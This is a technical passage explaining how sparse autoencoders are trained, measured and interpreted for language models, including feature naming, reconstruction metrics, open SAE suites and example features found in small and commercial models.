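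The penalty includes the decoder norm so that training can't reduce the penalty just by rescaling. If the penalty counted only the strengths, training could halve every strength and double every decoder list, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero without making the features any sparser. With the norm included, this rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged.

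Another solution is to reset every decoder direction to length one during training, as in *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Anthropic did the same in *Towards Monosemanticity* but later switched to the norm-weighted penalty, which it considered the most important improvement in its 2024 recipe. After training with that penalty, Anthropic rescales each direction to length one and multiplies the feature's strength by the old length, so that strengths are comparable across features.

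### The three directions again

The Shakespeare, volcano and income tax example from the background section is small enough to work through by hand with these formulas. Its three directions are (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Suppose the SAE's decoder directions are the same three, each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, and all biases are zero.

An activation of strength 2 along direction 1 is (2, 0). The encoder's weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into features (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which is the original activation, so the error is zero.

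If directions 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, their sum is (½, √3/2), and the encoder returns the features (0.5, 0.5, 0), as in the earlier table. The decoder adds half of each direction and gets half the original activation, with a squared error of 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.25. The error comes from the encoder, because the same decoder would have reproduced the activation exactly from the correct features, (1, 1, 0).

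Training can move the encoder weights away from the decoder directions, but that doesn't fix every case. If the weights for feature 1 become (1, 0.58), its strength is correct when directions 1 and 2 occur together but falls to zero when directions 1 and 3 do. An encoder that makes a single pass has to compromise between such cases.

For each token, a trained SAE returns a short list of feature numbers with their strengths. The reconstruction error is a list of D unlabeled numbers. The features are also unlabeled at this stage. For example, the feature that Templeton and colleagues identified with the Golden Gate Bridge was number 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary.

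### Shrinkage, and ways to avoid it

The obvious measure of sparsity is the number of active features, but this number changes in jumps, so it gives a gradient-based optimiser no direction to move in. The L1 penalty changes smoothly and tends to push feature strengths to zero, but it also reduces the strengths of features that should be active.

Take one feature with a direction of length one, an activation that extends 2 along it, and λ = 0.1. The loss is

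(2 − f)² + 0.1f

and its minimum is at f = 1.95, not 2. The small error of 0.0025 is worth accepting because it saves 0.005 in penalty. More generally, an isolated feature comes out too weak by λ/2, and a feature whose correct strength is below λ/2 disappears. With λ = 5 the reduction is 2.5, on a scale where a typical activation with 4,096 dimensions has a length of 64. Strong features barely notice this, but it could remove many weak ones.

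Gao and colleagues measured the effect in trained SAEs. They kept the decoder and the set of active features fixed, then searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, these strengths were higher on average than the ones the encoder produced, as the calculation above predicts.

TopK, the method Gao and colleagues proposed, drops the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the *k* largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This removes the systematic shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. But every token gets exactly *k* features, whether it is a comma or the last word of a difficult question, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably suboptimal. BatchTopK relaxes this constraint by applying the limit to a whole batch. With 4,096 tokens and an average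 of 64 features per token, it keeps the 262,144 largest strengths in the batch, so some tokens can have more features than others.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed gated SAEs in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, in response to the side effects of the L1 penalty. One part of the encoder determines whether a feature is active and another estimates its strength, two decisions that the ReLU combines. Gated SAEs keep a sparsity penalty but apply it to the first part, so it no longer pulls the estimated strengths down.

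JumpReLU reaches a similar result with a threshold for each feature. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. This can remove small interference without lowering the true readings, whereas subtracting a constant before an ordinary ReLU would lower them. The loss penalises the number of active features directly. Because that number changes in jumps, training uses an approximate gradient for values near the threshold.

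None of these designs is clearly the best. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave the best overall trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with Gated SAEs comparable on some measures. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a suite of SAEs, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe JumpReLU as a slight improvement over the alternatives. They also say they are now less excited about basic research into new SAE designs, which is understandable if the remaining gains are this small.

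Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, which arises as a dictionary grows. Broad features may split into narrower ones, or a narrow feature may take over cases that a broader one should cover. Matryoshka training puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first group to reconstruct the activation on its own. A larger group that contains the first must then do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early features cannot rely on the later ones, so they must stay general. Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement of the *Gemma Scope 2* suite (2025) that the technique helps SAEs find more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the company's earlier release. The technical paper, however, lists whether Matryoshka training resolves feature splitting as an open question.

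### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model but not the computation that produced it. Related tools use the same encoder and decoder with different inputs or targets:

| Tool | Input | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activation at one site | The same activation |
| Transcoder | Input to one layer's MLP | That MLP's output |
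| Crosscoder | Activations from several sites or models | The same set of activations |
| Cross-layer transcoder | MLP inputs from several layers | The MLP outputs of those layers |

A transcoder is a sparse replacement for an MLP that makes computations easier to trace. When a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is linear, so the researcher can calculate it from the weights without analyzing the original MLP. McDougall and colleagues also trained skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output. The map handles the part of the MLP's computation that a linear function can capture, and the features only need to account for the rest. In their tests, this gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity.

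A language model can spread a concept over several layers. SAEs trained separately on each layer might each learn their own version of it, whereas a crosscoder can represent it with one feature that has a direction in every layer. Some crosscoders are "weakly causal", which means that each feature reads from one layer and can help reconstruct only that layer and later ones. Without this restriction, a feature could use information from a late layer to reconstruct an earlier one, although the model computes from earlier layers to later ones.

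### Millions of features

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues first showed that the method could work on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs at the same point in the model. In each SAE, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

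| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

So although the third dictionary was eight times as large as the second, it had only about 4.3 times as many live features. Anthropic's recipe had left fewer than 1% of features dead in small models, so the problem seems to have grown with scale.

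Dead features are hard to revive because a feature that is never active normally receives no gradient. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they took no precautions. To reduce this, they started training with the encoder equal to the transposed decoder, so that each feature initially responds to its own direction, and added a second loss that uses the dead features to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. With these changes, only 7% of features were dead in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. However, a live feature may still have no meaning that a person can recognize.

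Both teams used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs and used to predict the results of larger ones. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues found that the lowest loss they could reach fell roughly as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

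Gao and colleagues doubted this was the right target, since a larger dictionary makes a lower error easier to reach even if its features are no better. They also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew as roughly the 0.65 power of the number of features. Doubling the dictionary requires about 1.6 times as many tokens and about three times the compute, because each token also takes twice as much compute to process.

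They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error with the same number of active features. The formula fit the data better when it included a minimum error that no increase in size would remove. This may be because activations contain structure or noise that a sparse sum of directions can't capture. OpenAI said that representing all of GPT-4's concepts might take billions or trillions of features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts*.

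### Open suites

Most researchers don't train their own dictionaries at this scale. They download them, and the choice of open suites has grown considerably since 2024.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs at three sites in every layer and transcoders for every layer. It also includes crosscoders over four selected layers of each model and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. All of these also come in versions for the chat-tuned models. The team made those versions by continuing to train the original SAEs on chat conversations, which takes less compute than starting again. In total, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

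*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers every layer of seven models, with two SAEs per layer, or 544 SAEs in total. These suites take up a lot of space. For the largest dense model, Qwen3.5-27B, each SAE has 5,120 inputs and 81,920 features, so its encoder and decoder together hold about 840 million weights. The 128 SAEs for the model's 64 layers hold around 107 billion weights, roughly four times as many as the model itself.

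SAEs can also be trained on a smaller scale. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 NVIDIA H20 GPUs to train a suite for the chat-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models. They covered every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine layers of the largest. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a self-trained set on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers. Each was trained on 110 million tokens of code, compared with the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used for a single SAE. That may be enough for code, but the features can't be assumed to cover much outside programming.

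| Models | Features per SAE | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, chat-tuned | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, code only | 40,960 | 50 |

These dictionaries are all much smaller than the 2024 dictionary of 34 million features. The open suites instead cover many layers and sites, which helps researchers follow a computation through a model. But a rare concept is less likely to have its own feature in a smaller dictionary.

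### Measuring the reconstruction

Four measures appear in most papers. L0 is the average number of active features per token. The share of dead features shows how much of the dictionary goes unused. Variance explained compares the squared reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (SAE's error / error of guessing the average)

For the fourth measure, researchers replace the real activation with the reconstruction while the model runs, then measure how much the model's next-token prediction loss increases. This increase is called the delta loss, or splice cost.

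These measures pull against one another. Anthropic trained SAEs on the residual stream of a four-layer model with three values of λ and got the following results:

| λ | L0 | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 74.5% | 83.9% |

No row in this table is the correct one, because an SAE with 82 active features gives a better copy than one with nine but a longer list to read. L0 can also be unstable. In some of Anthropic's runs, training for twice as long with half as many features changed the reconstruction error by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

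Comparisons across suites also need care. McDougall and colleagues found that delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream than for MLP or attention outputs, whereas He and colleagues found that attention outputs did worst. These results may not conflict, because the two teams studied different models and collected attention outputs on opposite sides of a final linear transformation.

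### When variance explained misleads

Variance explained gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more. This is usually reasonable, but many language models have massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets a high score almost regardless of how well it reproduces the others.

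If the dominant direction has a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside that direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, *w* is about 0.97, so the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction is about 33 times the unexplained share of the total variance. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the total variance leaves around 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the most extreme case, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

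Published suites seem less affected. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share was about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction, and in several other suites normalisation had already reduced the problem. Before training, the Qwen Team filters out extremely large activations, many of which occur at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan instead remove the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on what is left, and add the direction back to the output. This cut the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

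Delisle and Tan's experiments also suggest that the L1 penalty helps separate training runs learn the same features. A TopK SAE can reproduce the dominant direction with one aligned feature, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel, and its loss is the same either way. When they trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 several times, only 6.4% of the 50 most important features in one run had a close match in another. Adding a small L1 penalty raised this to 94.9% and changed L0 and reconstruction error by less than 1%, though most of the top 50 were still only partly aligned.

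### A 98% score and a tenth of the compute

The "loss recovered" column above needs a further warning. It places the spliced model on a scale between the intact model and one whose activations at that site have all been set to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so a score of 0% corresponds to a very high loss. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12.0, and the loss with the SAE is 2.2. The score is 98%, which sounds close to perfect even though the SAE raised the loss by 10%.

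However, developers spend a lot of compute on small reductions in loss. If tenfold more training compute lowers the loss by 11%, a plausible figure, then going from 2.2 to 2.0 takes nearly seven times the compute. Inserting the SAE raises the loss from 2.0 back to 2.2, which cancels the gain from most of the training compute.

Gao and colleagues reported both numbers for their largest SAE, which recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on the linear scale. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. They argued that the second figure was the more natural one, which seems right. That figure is for a single SAE at a single layer. Replacing activations at many layers at once would probably do more damage, though not necessarily in proportion to the number of layers.

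Calculating the compute figure requires a curve of loss against training compute for comparable models. Outside researchers often lack this curve, so many papers report the plain delta loss instead. The features may still be useful when the gap is large, because an SAE could miss much of what the model computes and still isolate the one concept a researcher needs.

Part of the gap comes from training only on squared error, which doesn't distinguish the small errors that matter to later layers from those that don't. McDougall and colleagues therefore gave a few of their SAEs a short final round of training that also penalised changes in the model's predictions. This targets the damage directly, but the SAE then partly models what later layers use, not only the activation itself.

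A perfect score on all of these measures would not guarantee useful features. As Gao and colleagues point out, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store a separate direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation exactly with only one active feature per token, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how the model organises its concepts.

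## How features are named and how the names are checked

Training gives every feature in an SAE a number and a direction, but not a name. To find out what a feature stands for, someone has to look at the text that makes it active and propose a description. A person can do this for a few hundred features, but for a dictionary of millions, a language model writes the descriptions and usually another checks them. This is called automated interpretation.

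### From a number to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for this, and several later projects follow it closely. They ran language models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each SAE feature was active. They then prompted another model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write a short description of each feature's pattern from 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One feature was active in snippets containing "will return to", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression". The model described the pattern as prepositions and verbs for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

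*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat such descriptions as hypotheses, so the next step is to test them on new text. The oldest test is simulation, which OpenAI used on neurons in 2023. A judge model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the judge only identifies which snippets activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees snippets with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens.

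Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost about $590 by detection and $18,700 by simulating one token at a time. The cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing, don't seem to be worse. On 81 descriptions that people also rated, the scores' rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the tests catch different faults. One description, of verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it was right about the tokens but too vague about the contexts.

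For an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random descriptions scored 0.51. The feature was active in half of the test snippets, so guessing would score 0.5. A typical description therefore scored about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark that several later studies use, tests each description on 14 sequences, four in which the feature is active and ten chosen at random. Most features are inactive on nearly all text, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding test, in which the judge guesses how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the actual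 activations.

As with neurons, a low score can also come from a bad description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose therefore propose leaving the description out. The judge sees several snippets that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the intruder.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Naming a feature after a concept involves two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the concept is present when the feature is active. Anthropic's researchers use "specificity" for the share of active cases in which the concept is present, though statisticians usually call this precision and use "specificity" for something else. The second claim is that the feature is active when the concept is present, and the share of such cases in which it is active is the sensitivity.

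Suppose we check a feature with the name "Golden Gate Bridge" on 10,000 snippets and get these invented counts:

| | About the bridge | Not about the bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Feature inactive | 55 | 9,895 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The specificity is 45/50, or 90%, but the sensitivity is 45/100, or 45%. The detection score would still be about 95% given equal numbers of active and inactive snippets, because a judge that always recognised the bridge would classify 90% of the active ones and 99.4% of the inactive ones correctly. The 55 missed snippets are so rare among the inactive ones that a random sample would probably contain none of them.

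The best-known early evidence concerned specificity. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features that Templeton and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the description was irrelevant to the text, a 1 that it was only vaguely related or applied elsewhere in the passage, a 2 that it loosely fit the highlighted words, and a 3 that it fit them cleanly. Strong activations matched the descriptions well for all four features, and weak ones less well. The researchers had picked these features for their straightforward meanings, so the ratings are weak evidence about typical features.

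They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write the descriptions and predict the activity. The features were significantly more interpretable on average and scored higher on the 0-to-3 scale. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these features didn't simply duplicate individual neurons. Researchers have since disputed how hard neurons are to interpret.

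Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of text about the concept. Turner, Jermyn and Batson tried to collect one in a July 2024 update to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. For each of the same four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets from 0 to 10 for relevance. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to study this way. For the other three (brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions), the named feature was inactive in most of the snippets where the concept was clearly present. For example, the brain science feature did not activate on a passage about axon growth in the central nervous system, and the tourist attraction feature did not activate on one about Angkor Wat.

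Other features were active in some of the places where the brain science feature was not. One of them was often active near the word "brain". Several features may therefore represent a broad topic together, but Turner, Jermyn and Batson could not account for every clear case this way.

### Writing test sentences

A researcher can also test a guess about a feature by writing new text. Templeton and colleagues tested a feature that was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python function. It might have been specific to Python, so they put the same bug into C and Scheme code, and the feature was active there too. It might have detected typos in general, so they put "rihgt" into a set of walking directions in English, and the feature stayed inactive. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, neither of which is a typo. They concluded that the feature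 represents a broad range of coding errors, though they suspected that other features cover other kinds of error.

This is a prompt-level technique with a different measurement. The researchers kept the misspelling and changed the text around it, much as a BLiMP pair keeps the topic and changes the verb, but they recorded how strongly a feature activated instead of a sentence's probability. Feature-level work therefore relies on the same skill in choosing inputs, and it too can miss what happens on inputs that nobody tried.

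Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated the writing of test texts. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activate a feature, but no description of the feature, and had it write ten similar texts. They then counted how many of these activated the feature. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

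The quality of the new texts doesn't seem to explain why they failed to activate features. Annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with snippets that did activate it, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the snippets, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

The 6% figure probably understates the problem for the whole dictionary. In SAEs of this size, the researchers had to exclude 79% of features because they were too rare or often became inactive when the text was cut short. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs. It was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

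Even so, these numbers are far better than Anthropic's results for brain science and transit, probably because Tian and colleagues generated texts like a feature's own examples, while Anthropic looked for texts that matched a feature's name. A feature can be reliable for a narrow concept and still miss most cases of the broader concept it is named after.

### Names that fit only part of a feature

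The choice of examples can make a name too narrow or too vague. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples concern buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A description based only on those examples scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the feature's whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and a description that covered them scored 0.93. For a feature about food, the strongest examples worked better. They led to a clear description that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

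On average, the wider sample works better. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) suggests how much names based on the strongest examples miss. When the judge predicted from a name that a feature was active, it was right 85% of the time, but it found only 64% of the active cases.

A feature's name often doesn't cover its weak activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature is weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for which parts. Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned about this, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. The mismatch matters more to someone who counts every nonzero value as a sign that the concept is present.

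Names also depend on the text that researchers search. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the 131,000 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B were never active in 10 million tokens from one dataset, compared with only 1% in another dataset that was closer to the SAE's training data. Features that were active got similar scores on both datasets, so the main risk is that a feature gets no name, or one based on a few examples.

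An accurate name may still not distinguish a feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small models, and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The most common labels all concern grammar, so a random sample of features would probably share labels less often.

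Detection can't reveal this problem, because "plural nouns" might predict all 101 features well. McCann proposes testing whether the judge can use a name to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that activate its closest neighbours instead. A name that fits both equally well would score about 0.5. The test is sensible but would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score.

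Most names also describe only what activates a feature, not its effect on the output. Finding that effect requires steering. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature that is active on words about cats but promotes words like "cute" and "lovely", so either "cat" or "cute" alone would be an incomplete name. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, although its description scored only 0.6 on detection.

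### Rare features and busy ones

Researchers often summarise an SAE by averaging the scores of a random sample of its features. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 then counts as much as one that is active on every fifth token. In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

weighted score = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

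Here sᵢ is the interpretability score of feature *i*, and pᵢ is the share of tokens on which it is active. The sum of the pᵢ is L0. The weighted score is therefore the score we would expect if we pooled the active features from every token and picked one at random.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, which is easier to see with numbers. An SAE might have 10,000 features, of which 9,900 each detect one rare pair of words, are active on one token in 100,000 and score 0.9. The other 100 do nearly all the reconstruction, are each active on a fifth of all tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.10. About 20 features are active on a typical token, and almost none of them make sense.

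Weighting also changed the results for real SAEs. When the team compared several designs on the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. With weighting, nearly all the designs scored worse as L0 rose, and the most frequently active features tended to be the hardest to interpret. The team found a training penalty that removes most of these features, but wasn't sure they should be removed, since they may represent something real that nobody has managed to interpret. The weights also depend on the dataset, because a feature that is rare on web pages may be common in chat.

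### Separating labelled concepts

Another way to avoid relying on descriptions is to start from text that people have already sorted by concept. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, published in the Findings of the EACL 2026 conference, did this with five datasets. They compared SAE features with the individual numbers in the base model's activations. For each of these units, they measured how its values were distributed for each concept and how far apart the distributions were:

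separation = √((H(mixture) − average H(concept)) / log₂ *k*)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, *k* is the number of concepts, and the mixture is the average of the *k* distributions. A score of 0 means that the unit's value gives no clue about the concept, and 1 means that the value always gives it away. These are the averages over all units for Gemma 2 2B:

| Dataset | Base model | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
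|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs did better on all five datasets, though the gain on emotions was modest. They also had fewer units shared between concepts. The researchers listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. In the base model, about 38% of these units appeared on all four lists, compared with 18% in the smaller SAE.

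The advantage may be smaller than the table suggests. The individual numbers in a layer's activation are a weak baseline, because we have little reason to expect each one to correspond to a concept. The researchers also gave a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all came from one concept. A feature that was active only once would score 1 whatever it represented, so some of the gain could come from sparsity alone. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out that the method also needs concept labels. It therefore can't assess features for concepts that nobody labelled.

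Fereidouni and colleagues then tested whether better separation helps to remove a concept from the model without damaging others. When they weakened each activation according to how typical it was of the concept, removal was more selective with SAEs than with the base model in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they instead set the relevant units to zero, removal was more selective with SAEs in only 19 of 40, so the benefit of better separation depended on the removal method.

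### Interpretability and steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. If so, researchers could use interpretability scores to choose between SAEs. The test used 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench. To measure steering, a judge model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

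The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, if we pick two of these SAEs at random, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time. That is not reliable enough to choose an SAE by interpretability alone. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and SAEs with 520 or more showed no sign of a positive correlation. Each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, so these estimates are rough.

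Many features steer poorly, so Wang and colleagues selected the ones that changed the model's next-token predictions most when amplified. This raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. After selection, the correlation between steering score and interpretability was about −0.07, and they concluded that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features.

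This conclusion seems too strong. The −0.07 in the 2025 preprint is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection, and an SAE that already steers well has less room to improve by a large percentage. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the features with the most accurate names steer better than others in the same SAE.

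## What sparse autoencoders have found inside models

To list what a model represents, researchers began with one far too small to be useful. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

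The team had first tried to avoid using a second network by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, but neurons still responded to unrelated concepts. Training can favour such neurons because they can give a lower loss. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common concepts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for the first concept, the model predicts that concept's token correctly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

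### Arabic script in a one-layer model

One of the 4,096 features was active on text in Arabic script. This was convenient to test because a program can recognise the script from its characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its strength was above 5.

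The feature was not active on all Arabic text. In one sample it was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. The correlation between the feature's strength and the program's score was 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

To find out whether the model used this direction, the researchers set the feature to zero while the model ran. Predictions of Arabic characters got worse, and the only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. They also checked whether the SAE had merely copied a neuron. Among the 20 examples that most strongly activated each of the 512 neurons, they found Arabic script only once. The neuron most correlated with the feature was active on a mixture of non-English languages. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start,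 its dictionary had a similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two.

Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a single direction, or feature, for Arabic script, spread over many neurons that nobody would have labelled Arabic. Prompting alone would have shown only that the model continues Arabic text with Arabic characters. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this feature, and a similar one for DNA sequences, because both were easy to check.

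### Languages, images and abstract discussion

The features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language they showed, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge had the highest average activation of any feature.

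The same feature was active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. A feature for backdoors in software was active on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Some features were active on both instances and discussions of a concept, such as one that responded to code with a security vulnerability and to prose about security vulnerabilities. If this holds widely, an SAE trained on text that discusses a danger might detect the danger when it occurs, though the researchers call these observations very preliminary.

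Another feature seemed to represent addition in computer code. It was active on the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when the code defined it as multiplying them. It was also active when "bar" called another function that did the adding. When the researchers amplified the feature on a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3.

Prompting can show that a model gives the same answer in English and Japanese, or that it reads a function correctly. Either result could come from shared internal mechanisms or from separate ones for each case, and a feature that is active in all the cases is evidence that they are shared. Features for basic Python syntax were less general. They transferred to some extent to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell.

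### Rare concepts and missing boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. In tests like this one, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a name, took the five features most active on the name's last token, and had the model describe them. A person then judged whether any description singled out the named concept.

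They ran a larger version of the test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Concepts that were common in the training data nearly always had a feature, while rare ones often did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature followed a simple rule:

threshold frequency ≈ 1 / number of live features

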